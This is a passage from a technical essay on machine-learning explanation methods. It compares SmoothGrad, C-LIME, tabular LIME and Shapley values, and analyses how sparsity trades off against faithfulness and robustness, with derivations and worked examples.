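The SmoothGrad half of the proof is Stein's lemma, which is integration by parts. The Gaussian density $p$ satisfies $\nabla p(u) = -\Sigma^{-1}(u-x)\,p(u)$, so

$$\int \nabla f(u)\,p(u)\,du = -\int f(u)\,\nabla p(u)\,du = \Sigma^{-1}\int (u-x)\,f(u)\,p(u)\,du .$$

The boundary terms vanish because the Gaussian falls off so fast. The last integral is the covariance of $a$ and $f(a)$.

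For the C-LIME half, least squares minimises $\mathbb{E}[(f(a) - b - w^\top(a-x))^2]$ over the intercept $b$ and weights $w$. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b = \mathbb{E}[f(a)]$, and doing the same for $w$ gives $\Sigma w = \operatorname{cov}(a, f(a))$, which is the same expression.

For $f(x) = x_1^2$ at $x_1 = 1$ with independent noise, the average gradient is $\mathbb{E}[2(1+\varepsilon)] = 2$. The covariance of $\varepsilon$ with $(1+\varepsilon)^2 = 1 + 2\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2$ is $2\sigma^2$, and dividing this by $\sigma^2$ also gives 2.

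Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for every function, which is slightly too general because integration by parts fails when the model's output jumps. SmoothGrad gives a step function's only feature a score of zero, but C-LIME at the step returns $0.40/\sigma$, the true slope of the smoothed step. Decision trees and random forests are made of steps, so a fitted surrogate can give nonzero weight to features that averaged gradients score as zero.

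For models without jumps, C-LIME with unlimited samples gives unused features exactly zero, as SmoothGrad does, even if the noise is correlated across features.

### Finite samples give unused features some weight

With a limited number of samples, the two methods treat unused features differently. Suppose the model is again $f(x) = x_1^2$ at $x_1 = 1$, but the input has 100 features and the model uses only the first. We draw 1,000 noisy copies with $\sigma = 1$.

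Every gradient that SmoothGrad averages is exactly zero for the 99 unused features, so the average is too. Least squares uses the outputs $1 + 2\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_1^2$ instead of gradients. The linear part of the fit accounts for $2\varepsilon_1$, and the curvature leaves a residual of $\varepsilon_1^2 - 1$, which has a variance of 2. In any finite sample, this residual correlates slightly by chance with the noise in each unused feature, so the fit gives each one a nonzero coefficient, typically about $\sqrt{2/(1000-102)} \approx 0.05$ in size.

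| | SmoothGrad | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the used feature's score of 2 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Typical score of each unused feature | exactly 0 | 0.05 |
| Total absolute score of the 99 unused features | 0 | about 3.7 |
| Gini index | 0.99 | about 0.6 |
| Copies needed for an overall error of 0.1 | 400 | about 21,000 |

Each of the unused coefficients is small beside 2, but together they outweigh the one feature that matters. A user who counts non-zero scores finds 100 of them, for a model that uses one feature. (The overall error in the last row is the Euclidean distance from the exact explanation.)

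This leak occurs only if the model has some curvature. If the model is linear, there is no residual, and 101 samples are enough to recover all 100 weights and the intercept exactly. With fewer samples, infinitely many linear models fit the data perfectly, so least squares has no unique solution. A pixel-level C-LIME explanation of an ImageNet picture would take more than 150,000 queries. Using superpixels reduces the number of coefficients enough that a thousand queries can be sufficient.

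Agarwal and colleagues prove bounds on how many samples each method needs to come within a distance $\epsilon$ of its exact explanation, with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the gradient is never longer than $G$, SmoothGrad needs on the order of

$$\left(\frac{G}{\epsilon}\right)^2 \ln\frac{d}{\delta}$$

samples for $d$ features. For C-LIME on a model whose output lies between $-1$ and 1, the number is on the order of

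$$\frac{d\,\ln(d/\delta)}{\min\!\left(\epsilon\sigma^2,\; \epsilon\sigma^3/\lVert x\rVert,\; \lVert x\rVert,\; 1/\sigma^2\right)^2}.$$

The important difference is the factor $d$, which appears because one gradient contains $d$ numbers while one output is a single number. With $\delta = 0.05$, going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies $\ln(d/\delta)$ by about 1.9 and $d\ln(d/\delta)$ by about 190. The logarithm makes the SmoothGrad bound grow only slowly with $d$, and the average squared distance from the exact map is at most $G^2/n$ after $n$ samples, whatever the number of features.

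In their experiments, far fewer samples were enough. They trained small networks, with ten units per hidden layer, on a simulated dataset with 2 features, an online-shopping dataset with 11 and a bankruptcy dataset with 15. The average distance between the SmoothGrad and C-LIME explanations became small at about 100 perturbations. SmoothGrad converged faster than C-LIME, and both converged more slowly for a less accurate model (86% instead of 96% on the bankruptcy data). These results are encouraging for small tables, but they don't extend to inputs with more features than samples. Two explanations can also be close in total distance even if only one has exact zeros.

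The number of samples the bound requires keeps growing as $\sigma$ approaches zero, but in the experiments on the bankruptcy data the two methods agreed with fewer samples at smaller $\sigma$. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that their worst-case analysis causes this mismatch, and the quadratic example supports them. Because a smooth model is nearly linear over a small region, the residual in that example has a standard deviation proportional to $\sigma^2$. Least squares divides by $\sigma$, so each leaked coefficient is about $0.05\sigma$ and shrinks with the noise. For a step function at its jump, the residual stays the same size however narrow the noise is, so the leaked coefficients grow as $1/\sigma$, and the bound has to cover such functions too.

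### A ridge penalty shrinks scores and can spread them

A common suggestion is to regularise the surrogate. Agarwal and colleagues make it too, and refer to an appendix on regularisation. The appendix covers only the ridge penalty, however, which does not make explanations sparse. With a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of squared weights, the exact surrogate becomes

$$w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\operatorname{cov}(a, f(a)).$$

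If the noise is independent with the same variance in every feature, the surrogate's coefficients are the SmoothGrad map multiplied by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$. Every score shrinks by the same proportion, so the support (the set of features with non-zero scores) and the Gini index stay the same for every value of $\lambda$.

If the noise is correlated, the ridge penalty can make a sparse explanation dense. Let $f(x) = x_1$, with two features whose noise has variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The covariance of the features with the output is (1, 0.5), because the second feature tends to move with the first. Unpenalised least squares corrects for this and returns (1, 0). The ridge penalty makes the correction incomplete:

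| Penalty λ | Surrogate weights | Second weight as a share of the first | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | (0.89, 0.05) | 6% | 0.44 |
| 1 | (0.47, 0.13) | 29% | 0.28 |
| 10 | (0.089, 0.041) | 47% | 0.18 |

The squared penalty is larger for one large weight than for two smaller ones with the same sum. Once the penalty has pulled the first weight below 1, some of the output is unexplained, and a correlated feature can account for part of it while adding little to the penalty. As $\lambda$ grows, the ratio of the second weight to the first approaches the correlation between the two features, 50%.

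The size of this leak depends on how the software scales the penalty. The formula above uses the average squared error, but the LIME library adds its penalty of 1 to a weighted sum of squared errors. With 5,000 samples of weight close to 1, the equivalent $\lambda$ is about 0.0002, and the second feature in the example would get a weight of about 0.0001, which is far smaller than ordinary sampling error.

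Perturbations are correlated in LIME as described in 2016. The number of words kept in each copy is random, so words tend to be kept or removed together. In a long text where the fraction kept is uniform between 0 and 1, the correlation between keeping one word and keeping another is about one third before the proximity weights are applied.

The penalty matters more when the kernel is narrow, because the proximity weights then add up to very little while the penalty stays at 1. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, explained a random forest trained on a wine dataset and found that LIME returned only zeros at a kernel width of 0.1. Almost all the weight was on the input itself, so there was hardly any variation left to fit. An all-zero explanation is perfectly sparse by any count of non-zero scores, but it is useless because it doesn't identify any feature that matters to the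 prediction.

Gaudel and colleagues' alternative, S-LIME, draws continuous perturbations from a narrower region instead of down-weighting distant ones. Without a limit on the number of features, its weights approach the gradient as the region shrinks, as expected from Theorem 1. A random forest's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a very narrow region again gives all-zero weights. They recommend a wider region for such models.

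### The lasso returns a thresholded SmoothGrad map

Replacing the squared weights in the penalty with absolute weights does produce exact zeros. With independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and unlimited samples, we can work out which ones. Write $s$ for the exact SmoothGrad map. By Theorem 1, the covariance of the noise with the output is $\sigma^2 s$, so the expected squared error of a surrogate with weights $w$ is

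$$\operatorname{Var} f(a) - 2\sigma^2 w^\top s + \sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2 = \sigma^2\lVert w - s\rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

Fitting the model is therefore the same as fitting its SmoothGrad map. Adding the lasso penalty $\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$ leaves a separate problem for each feature, to minimise $\sigma^2(w_j - s_j)^2 + \lambda|w_j|$, with the solution

$$w_j = \operatorname{sign}(s_j)\,\max\!\left(|s_j| - \frac{\lambda}{2\sigma^2},\; 0\right).$$

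This operation, called soft-thresholding, moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount, here $\lambda/(2\sigma^2)$, and sets scores smaller in magnitude than that amount to zero.

The function $x_1 + 0.1\sin(10x_2) + \max(0, x_3 - 1)$ has a SmoothGrad map of about (1, 0.011, 0.0004) at the origin with $\sigma = 0.3$. A lasso surrogate with $\lambda = 0.01$ subtracts 0.056 from each score, stopping at zero, and returns (0.944, 0, 0). The last two scores become zero because they are smaller than 0.056, even though the function uses both $x_2$ and $x_3$.

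The threshold depends strongly on the smoothing scale. At the same $\lambda = 0.01$, it is 0.005 for $\sigma = 1$ but 2 for $\sigma = 0.05$, large enough to remove even the first feature. If a user narrows the noise to get a more local explanation without changing the penalty, the explanation becomes sparser whether or not the model is sparser there.

By the same calculation, LIME's original selection step keeps the $K$ SmoothGrad scores with the largest absolute values in this setting and sets the rest to zero (top-$K$ selection). As the penalty falls, features enter the model in order of the absolute value of their scores. After $K$ have entered, the least-squares refit undoes the shrinkage and restores their original scores.

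With finite samples, the lasso can also remove the small nonzero scores that least squares gives to unused features. In the quadratic example with 99 unused features, a threshold of 0.1 ($\lambda = 0.2$) still leaves two or three of them with nonzero scores on average. At a threshold of 0.2, the chance that any keep a nonzero score is about one in a thousand, but the used feature's score falls from 2 to about 1.8. That threshold would also usually set to zero a feature that the model did use but whose score was only 0.15.

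The simple thresholding rule fails when the noise is correlated. In the two-feature example where ridge gave weight to the unused feature, the lasso with $\lambda = 1$ returns (0.5, 0), which keeps that feature at zero. But suppose that $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ and that an unused third feature has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the other two, which are independent of each other. With all variances equal to 1 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the exact lasso surrogate is about (0.64, 0.64, 0.18). The lasso includes the third feature because weight on it can partly replace weight on both of the others but is penalized only once.

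### Tabular LIME on linear models

The default LIME procedure for tables of numbers differs enough from C-LIME to need its own analysis. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) provides one, but leaves out feature selection.

By default, the library cuts each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. To make a perturbed sample, it picks a bin at random for each feature independently, then draws a value within that bin. The surrogate receives only one binary variable per feature, which is 1 if the sampled value falls in the same bin as the original input's value and 0 otherwise. Any two inputs that share all their bins therefore get the same explanation, up to sampling error.

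For a linear model with weights $\theta_j$ and $p$ bins per feature, the coefficient with unlimited samples is

$$\beta_j = \theta_j\left(m_{j,b^*} - \frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b\neq b^*} m_{j,b}\right),$$

where $m_{j,b}$ is the average sampled value of feature $j$ in bin $b$, and $b^*$ is the input's bin. A feature with $\theta_j = 0$ gets a coefficient of zero. Garreau and von Luxburg prove the same for unused features in general, not only in linear models. So tabular LIME also passes the basic test that a sparse linear model should have a sparse explanation, apart from sampling error.

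However, the factor in brackets differs between features, whereas C-LIME multiplies all weights by the same number. Suppose the model is $x_1 + x_2$ and both features are uniform between $-2$ and 2, so the bins average $-1.5$, $-0.5$, 0.5 and 1.5. An input in the top bin for $x_1$ and the next bin down for $x_2$ gets coefficients of 2 and 0.67, although the model weights the two features equally.

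The factor can even be zero. With five bins instead of four, the middle bin of a symmetric feature has the same average as the other bins combined. If the input falls in that bin, the feature vanishes from the explanation however heavily the model relies on it. Garreau and von Luxburg tested a linear model with ten features and showed that changing the number of bins from four to five took all ten coefficients to nearly zero, both in the formula and in 100 runs of the software. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), their earlier analysis of a simplified version of the method, found that changing a parameter can make important features disappear. A sparse explanation from tabular LIME is therefore weak evidence that the model is sparse.

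Binning also introduces sampling error for models that C-LIME would recover exactly. A yes-or-no indicator can't reproduce a straight line, so even a linear model leaves a residual. For $f(x) = x_1$ with the same uniform features and an input in the top bin, the used feature scores 2 and each unused feature typically scores about 0.02 with the default 5,000 samples. The theoretical guarantee requires the number of samples to grow with the seventh power of the number of features, but in tests with 10 and 20 features, results with the default number matched the formula well. Garreau and von Luxburg also checked the ridge penalty. They could not distinguish results at the default penalty of 1 from ordinary least squares, and shrinkage became visible only when the penalty was comparable to the number of samples.

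For nonlinear models, a larger source of density is the region the samples cover. The samples range over all the training data, and the kernel only reduces the influence of those that differ from the input in many bins. Take $f(x) = x_1 + \max(0, x_2 - 1)$, again with uniform features, at an input with $x_2 = -1.8$. The output doesn't respond to $x_2$ until $x_2$ has risen by 2.8, which is most of the feature's range. SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.3$ would give $x_2$ a score far below one billionth. Tabular LIME gives it $-0.17$, because the outputs in the input's own bin are lower than the average elsewhere. A narrower kernel doesn't change this score, because the kernel width cancels out of the formula when the model is a sum of one-feature functions.

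### Shapley values for unused features

Shapley values, another popular kind of feature score, come from a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players are the features, and the payoff of a set of features is the model's expected output when those features are fixed at the input's values and the others vary. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in payoff when it is added to the set, over all orders in which the features can be added.

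Kernel SHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, is also a weighted linear fit, as Garreau and von Luxburg explain. It is close to LIME's fit but uses no bins. Each feature has one indicator for whether it keeps its original value, and the weights are chosen to recover the Shapley values. The fit's density depends on how the missing features vary.

If the removed features vary independently of the kept ones, a feature the model doesn't use never changes the payoff, so its value is exactly zero. For a linear model, the value of feature $j$ is $\theta_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$. A sparse linear model therefore again has a sparse explanation, and a feature at its average gets zero even if the model uses it.

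The alternative is to draw the missing features from their distribution given the ones that are kept, which avoids unrealistic combinations such as a two-metre-tall toddler. A feature the model doesn't use can then still affect the payoff, because knowing its value can change the expected values of the others. Suppose $f(x) = x_1$, the input is (1, 1), and the two features are jointly Gaussian with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The expected output is 0 when neither feature is known and 1 when the first is known, with or without the second. When only the second is known, it is 0.5, because $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected value of $x_1$ to 0.5.

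The second feature adds 0.5 if it joins first and nothing if it joins last, an average of 0.25. The first feature adds 1 if it joins first and 0.5 if it joins last, an average of 0.75. The linear fit gives the same answer. Its weights must add up to the full payoff of 1 while staying as close as possible to the single-feature payoffs of 1 and 0.5. Those payoffs add up to 1.5, so the fit subtracts 0.25 from each and returns (0.75, 0.25).

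This 0.25 correctly measures how much knowing $x_2$ helps to predict the output, even though changing $x_2$ while holding $x_1$ fixed would not change the output. Neither sampling error nor a penalty contributes to the 0.25.

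## What theory says sparsity costs in faithfulness and robustness

The lasso and top-k selection will shorten any explanation, even if the model uses every feature. The resulting loss of faithfulness and robustness depends on how the model spreads its weight across features, and we can calculate it for a linear surrogate.

### The cost of dropping coefficients

With independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each feature, the expected squared error of a surrogate with weights $w$ exceeds its minimum by $\sigma^2\lVert w - s\rVert^2$, where $s$ is the exact SmoothGrad map. Setting a group $D$ of coefficients to zero, and leaving the rest at their best values, therefore raises the error by

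$$\sigma^2 \sum_{j\in D} s_j^2 .$$

Refitting the remaining coefficients doesn't help, because with independent noise the best value of each one doesn't depend on which others are in the fit.

A linear model with 100 features and a weight of 1 on each has output variance $100\sigma^2$ over the noisy copies. Any ten features account for $10\sigma^2$, so a ten-feature explanation explains 10% of the variance. If the model has ten weights of 1 and ninety of 0, an explanation with those ten features explains all of the variance. Many models lie between these extremes. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/100, the ten features with the largest weights explain about 95% of the variance, even though no weight is zero.

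For a nonlinear model, even the full linear surrogate has some error. For example, the function $x_1^2$ at $x_1 = 1$ with $\sigma = 1$ has an output variance of 6, and the best linear fit explains 4 of it. Dropping coefficients adds to this error.

The lasso also shrinks the scores it keeps, which adds error beyond that from dropping features. When it turned the map (1, 0.011, 0.0004) into (0.944, 0, 0), shrinking the first score added about 25 times as much error as dropping the other two. Refitting the remaining features by least squares removes this extra error.

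Correlated perturbations make short explanations look better. Suppose a linear model has 100 features, each with weight 1, and every pair of features has a correlation of 0.5. A surrogate refitted on any ten features explains about 92% of the variance, because those ten carry much of the information about the other ninety. But each of the ten gets a coefficient of about 9.2 instead of 1, and the other ninety get 0. The surrogate therefore predicts the output well under these perturbations but has the wrong weight for every feature.

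Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro (2008) prove in *Low ℓ1-Norm and Guarantees on Sparsifiability* that, for any linear predictor $w$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, there is a predictor that uses only on the order of $(\lVert w\rVert_1/\epsilon)^2$ features and has an expected loss at most $\epsilon$ higher, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. They also show that this bound is tight.

The bound on a sparse approximation's error doesn't depend on the total number of features. If the features lie between $-1$ and 1, we can draw $k$ of them with probabilities proportional to their absolute weights, and give each draw a weight of $\lVert w\rVert_1/k$ with the original sign. The typical error is then at most $\lVert w\rVert_1/\sqrt{k}$. If the absolute weights sum to 1, a hundred draws keep the typical error to at most 0.1, even if the model has 100,000 features.

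However, that error is absolute. If those 100,000 features have equal weights and vary independently around zero, the output typically moves by about 0.003 or less, so an explanation with no features would also meet a tolerance of 0.1.

### Why smoothing makes explanations robust

Agarwal and colleagues prove a robustness result that doesn't depend on sparsity. They state in Theorem 2 that if the model's gradient is never longer than $G$, the exact SmoothGrad and C-LIME explanations are Lipschitz with constant $G/(2\sigma)$. The constant is slightly too small, but its dependence on $\sigma$ is right and the proof is short.

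Let $p_x$ be the Gaussian density centred at $x$. The smoothed maps at $x$ and $x'$ differ by

$$s(x) - s(x') = \int \nabla f(u)\,\big(p_x(u) - p_{x'}(u)\big)\,du,$$

and the length of this vector is at most $G\int |p_x - p_{x'}|\,du$. The last integral is twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two Gaussians give to the same event. Pinsker's inequality says that this distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, and for these Gaussians it equals $\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Putting the pieces together gives

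$$\lVert s(x)-s(x')\rVert \le \frac{G}{\sigma}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

Agarwal and colleagues equate the integral with the total variation distance, and so lose a factor of two. The function $f(x) = |x|$ is a counterexample to their printed constant. Its gradient never exceeds 1 in magnitude, but its smoothed gradient has a slope of about $0.80/\sigma$ at zero, more than the $0.5/\sigma$ their constant allows. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, derive the correct constant, $G/\sigma$, from Stein's lemma and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

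In the largest-of-four example, the inputs (0.01, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0.01, 0, 0) are 0.014 apart. Their gradients are 1.41 apart, but with $\sigma = 1$ their exact smoothed maps can differ by at most 0.014. This bound does not depend on the number of features.

Sampling error can be larger than the change this guarantee allows. In this example, two SmoothGrad runs on the same input, each using 50 copies with fresh noise, typically differ by about 0.17. When comparing two inputs, reusing the same noise for both removes most of this error.

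Agarwal and colleagues tested robustness on their three small tables. For each test input, they generated ten neighbours by adding noise with standard deviation 0.1 and recorded the largest change in the explanation. With $\sigma = 1$, the average of these changes approached zero as the number of perturbations grew. SmoothGrad levelled off at about 200 perturbations, closer to zero than C-LIME did. On the bankruptcy data, both methods needed fewer perturbations when $\sigma$ was smaller. The theorem is about exact averages, not how quickly samples approach them, so this result doesn't contradict it.

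A model whose gradient is already Lipschitz with constant $\beta$ doesn't need smoothing, and averaging the gradient preserves that constant at every $\sigma$. More generally, Tan and Tian (2023) prove in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that a model's robustness determines how robust its explanations are. They also show that composing a non-robust model with a kernel makes its explanations strictly more robust, but that with SmoothGrad this can make them less faithful.

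Robustness is also easy to achieve if nothing else matters. *On the (in)fidelity and sensitivity of explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) analyses sensitivity, a measure of how much an explanation changes with the input, and finds that a constant explanation is best by this measure alone. An explanation that gives every feature a score of zero is constant, and it is also as sparse as possible.

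### Training stability and fidelity to the gradient

Ye and Farnia study how retraining a model changes its map. They compare two training sets of $n$ examples that differ in one example, and define the stability error in terms of the worst-case difference this makes to the map, averaged over the randomness of training. They assume training runs stochastic gradient descent for $T$ steps, with step size at most $c/t$ at step $t$, on a loss whose gradient with respect to the network's weights changes at a rate of at most $\beta$.

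Theorem 5 bounds the stability error of the plain gradient map. Theorem 6 multiplies that bound by a factor proportional to

$$\sigma^{-1/(\beta c+1)},$$

so the guarantee improves with more smoothing. How fast it improves depends on $\beta c$. If $\beta c = 1$, doubling $\sigma$ divides the bound by 1.41. If $\beta c = 9$, it divides the bound by only 1.07. Ye and Farnia describe the improvement as a factor of $1/\sigma$, which is accurate only when $\beta c$ is close to zero. Their own estimate of $\beta$ grows with the square of a quantity built from the norms of the layers, so for a deep network the exponent may be tiny.

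With a large $\beta c$, the bound for the plain gradient is also roughly $(1+\beta c)\,T/(n-1)$ times the greatest possible distance between two maps. After a single pass over the data, the bound exceeds that distance and so guarantees nothing. The theorems are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Theorem 6 also requires the software to rescale the noisy copies to at most a fixed length. Without this, smoothing can't stabilise the maps of linear models. If one training run produces the weights (1, 0) and another produces (0, 1), SmoothGrad returns those same weights at every $\sigma$, so the two maps differ as much as they did before smoothing. Rescaling keeps the output bounded. The average slope of a bounded function under Gaussian noise is at most its largest absolute value divided by $\sigma$, so the maps shrink as $\sigma$ grows, and so do the differences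 between them.

Smoothing can also bring maps closer together without shrinking every score toward zero. Suppose one run learns $x_1 + 0.1\sin(10x_2)$ and another learns $x_1 - 0.1\sin(10x_2)$. At $x_2 = 0$ their gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are 2 apart. With $\sigma = 0.3$ the smoothed maps are 0.022 apart, and the first feature still has a score of 1.

The price is fidelity error, the distance between the smoothed map and the gradient. In Proposition 7, Ye and Farnia show that this is at most

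$$\Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m}$$

for a network with $m$ input features. The constant $\Lambda$ comes from the norms of the weight matrices and limits how fast the gradient can change between inputs. The other factor, $\sigma\sqrt{m}$, is an upper bound on the average length of the noise.

For a linear model, $\Lambda$ and the fidelity error are both zero at every $\sigma$, so the trade-off between stability and fidelity requires curvature. That curvature must also vary near the input. The gradient of $x_1^2$ changes at a constant rate, so the noise on either side of the input cancels and the smoothed gradient equals the original. For $x_2^3$ the rate changes, and the fidelity error at zero is $3\sigma^2$.

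The bound is loose for smooth models, where the error grows as $\sigma^2$ when $\sigma$ is small. The factor $\sqrt{m}$ matters only if many features contribute to the error. The bound can fail for ReLU networks because the proof covers only activation functions without corners. For example, just to the right of zero, $|x|$ has a gradient of 1 but a smoothed gradient near 0, so the error there is close to 1 no matter how small $\sigma$ is.

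We also can't tell from the fidelity error whether smoothing made the map denser. Smoothing the rippling function at $\sigma = 0.3$ gives an error of 0.99 and a sparser map by the Gini index, while smoothing the maximum of two features at (1, 0) with $\sigma = 1$ gives a smaller error, 0.34, and a denser map.

### Soft-thresholding and top-k selection

An analyst who smooths a map for robustness can then make it sparse by soft-thresholding it or keeping the top $k$ scores. These two operations affect the Lipschitz bound very differently.

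Soft-thresholding never moves two scores further apart, because the thresholded score has a slope of either 0 or 1 as a function of the original score. It therefore never increases the distance between two whole maps, and the bound of $G/\sigma$ still holds. Sparse MoreauGrad, a saliency method designed to be both sparse and robust, also uses soft-thresholding.

Top-k selection can turn a small change in a saliency map into a large one. With $\sigma = 1$, the smoothed map of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is (0.51, 0.49) at the input (0.035, 0) and (0.49, 0.51) at (0, 0.035). These maps are 0.028 apart, but keeping only the top score gives (0.51, 0) and (0, 0.51), which are 0.72 apart, about 25 times as far. This ratio grows without bound as the gap between the two scores shrinks, so top-k selection has no Lipschitz constant.

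We could try to get exactly $k$ scores without the jump by soft-thresholding with a moving threshold, equal to the $(k+1)$-th largest absolute score. This works, because the threshold can't change by more than the scores do. The resulting map changes by at most $1+\sqrt{k}$ times as much as the original. But it gives up a lot of faithfulness when scores are close:

| Rule | First map | Second map | Distance | Explained variance kept |
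|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | 0.028 | 100% |
| Soft-threshold at 0.2 | (0.31, 0.29) | (0.29, 0.31) | 0.028 | 84% |
| Top-1 | (0.51, 0) | (0, 0.51) | 0.72 | 52% |
| Subtract the second-largest score | (0.02, 0) | (0, 0.02) | 0.028 | 4% |

The last column is relative to the variance that the full linear surrogate explains. Restoring the surviving score to its original size would raise the 4% to 52% but also bring back the jump. The fixed threshold of 0.2 does well in both respects because it keeps both features.

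Near-ties cause all of these problems. If the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th largest absolute scores differ by $g$, the top $k$ features stay the same for any change in the input smaller than $g\sigma/(\sqrt{2}\,G)$. At the input (1, 0), where the map is (0.76, 0.24), the top feature therefore stays the same within a distance of 0.37.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A well-known "no-free-lunch" theorem in *Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) seems to rule out explanations that are both sparse and stable. It concerns algorithms that learn a linear predictor from $m$ training examples. An algorithm has a uniform stability bound $\beta_m$ if deleting any one example from any training set changes the loss at any test point by at most $\beta_m$. This $\beta_m$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ of Ye and Farnia.

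Their trivial bound is the largest loss the algorithm can have on a test point with label zero, over all allowed training sets and test inputs. More data doesn't reduce it, because a training set can repeat the worst example. They prove in Theorem 9 that when every feature may have an exact duplicate, the lasso's uniform stability bound is no better than the trivial bound computed without the duplicates. But ridge regression has a stability bound that shrinks as $1/m$.

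The proof relies on a tie between solutions. Suppose the lasso, fitted to a single feature, returns a weight of 0.9, and we add an exact copy of that feature. The weights (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9), and any split between them, now fit equally well and have the same penalty. We then add a training example in which the first copy is 0, the second is 10 and the label is 0. The solution (0.9, 0) predicts this example perfectly, so it is still optimal. If we delete the example, (0, 0.9) becomes optimal too, and a solver that returns it will predict 9 for the deleted example instead of 0.

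For this proof, an algorithm counts as sparse if, when two features are identical, some optimal solution puts all the weight on one of them. Ridge has no such solution, because its squared penalty favours an even split. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012), in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, extend the theorem from the lasso to sparse algorithms in general.

The worst case depends on two features that move together in every training example except one. Independent Gaussian perturbations almost never produce such a training set. With 100 features and 1,000 samples, the largest correlation between any two features is typically about 0.12. With unlimited samples, the lasso surrogate is the soft-thresholded SmoothGrad map, which is unique and changes continuously with the input. The theorem still applies formally, because uniform stability covers every possible training set, including those the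 sampler has practically no chance of drawing.

Positive results exist for features that aren't close to duplicates. *Near-Ideal Model Selection* analyses the lasso under a limit on coherence, essentially the largest correlation between any two features. *Overcomplete Representations*, by Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, proves that if coherence is low and the true representation is sparse enough, algorithms for finding sparse representations are locally stable, meaning that a little noise causes only a small error. *Generalization Bounds for High-dimensional M-estimation under Sparsity Constraint* (2020) shows that under a strong-signal condition, a fit limited to $k$ features selects a stable set with high probability. That condition is the statistical counterpart of the gap between the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th scores.

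An analyst can bring the problem back by perturbing features together, for instance by blurring neighbouring pixels as a block. If two pixels always change by the same amount, no surrogate can show which one the model uses, and a lasso surrogate may give weight to either.

The theorem matters more for the model being explained, because real training data often contain near-duplicate features, such as a customer's income in two consecutive years. If retraining switches a sparse model from one feature to the other, smoothing can't reconcile the two explanations, because the models themselves differ.

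### Stability selection

*Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2009) measures this instability with a procedure that works with the lasso or any other selection method. The procedure runs the selection on many random halves of the data and keeps the features whose selection frequency reaches a cut-off $\pi$, such as 90%. If the user tries several penalties, the procedure compares each feature's highest frequency with the cut-off.

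Under two assumptions, the expected number of irrelevant features that get through is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p},$$

where $p$ is the number of features and $q$ is the average number that the method selects from half of the data, counting every penalty tried. The assumptions are that the irrelevant features are statistically interchangeable and that the method does at least as well as random guessing. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that the first is stronger than one would wish.

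They tried the procedure on the expression levels of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so only those six could carry real information. A lasso tuned by cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes. Three of the six unshuffled genes stood out on a plot of the lasso coefficients, and at least four stood out on a plot of selection frequencies. A version that also randomized the penalties separated all six from the shuffled genes.

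Independent perturbations satisfy the first assumption by design. In the earlier example, a surrogate was fitted to $x_1^2$ on 1,000 copies, with 99 unused features. With a threshold of 0.1, each lasso fitted to half of the copies selects about eleven unused features. A 90% cut-off removes nearly all of them. The formula guarantees that at most 1.9 unused features remain on average, and a direct calculation with a normal approximation gives about 0.04.

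In this setting, though, counting has almost the same effect as raising the threshold on the full sample from 0.1 to 0.16. A feature that the model uses, with a score of 0.15, would be dropped more than half the time. The analyst can generate more perturbations, so increasing the sample size is a better way to tell a small score from an error.

Stability selection is more useful when the data are fixed, but it can then miss an important variable because selections are divided among near-duplicates. In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) prove that when several highly correlated proxies represent one important hidden variable, the lasso typically selects one proxy, while stability selection with the lasso can fail to select any. If two proxies are each selected in half the runs, neither reaches a 90% cut-off, so the procedure drops both even though every run selected one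 of them. The resulting model can predict worse than the lasso alone.

Their remedy is to treat correlated features as a cluster. Meinshausen and Bühlmann had already suggested measuring how often a selection includes at least one member of a group of related features. For the two years of income, that frequency would be close to 100%.

A group of correlated features still has to be turned into an explanation. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) describes a case with two signal features, $X_1$ and $X_3$, and a close substitute for each, $X_2$ and $X_4$. A stability measure that allows for substitutes may rate all four as stable, but a model with all four would be redundant. The paper argues that it is more natural to report four models, using the features $(X_1, X_3)$, $(X_1, X_4)$, $(X_2, X_3)$ and $(X_2, X_4)$. Each model is short, but retraining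 may lead to any of the four.

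## Tests on models and data whose relevant features are known

It is easy to see which features a formula like $x_1 + \max(0, x_2 - 1)$ uses, but to know which features a trained model uses, an experimenter has to plan in advance. One way is to restrict the model to a few features, so that a nonzero score on any other feature is an error. Another is to train an ordinary model on data created so that only a few features carry information. A nonzero score on an uninformative feature is then harder to judge, because the model may have learned to use that feature.

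### Models limited to a few features

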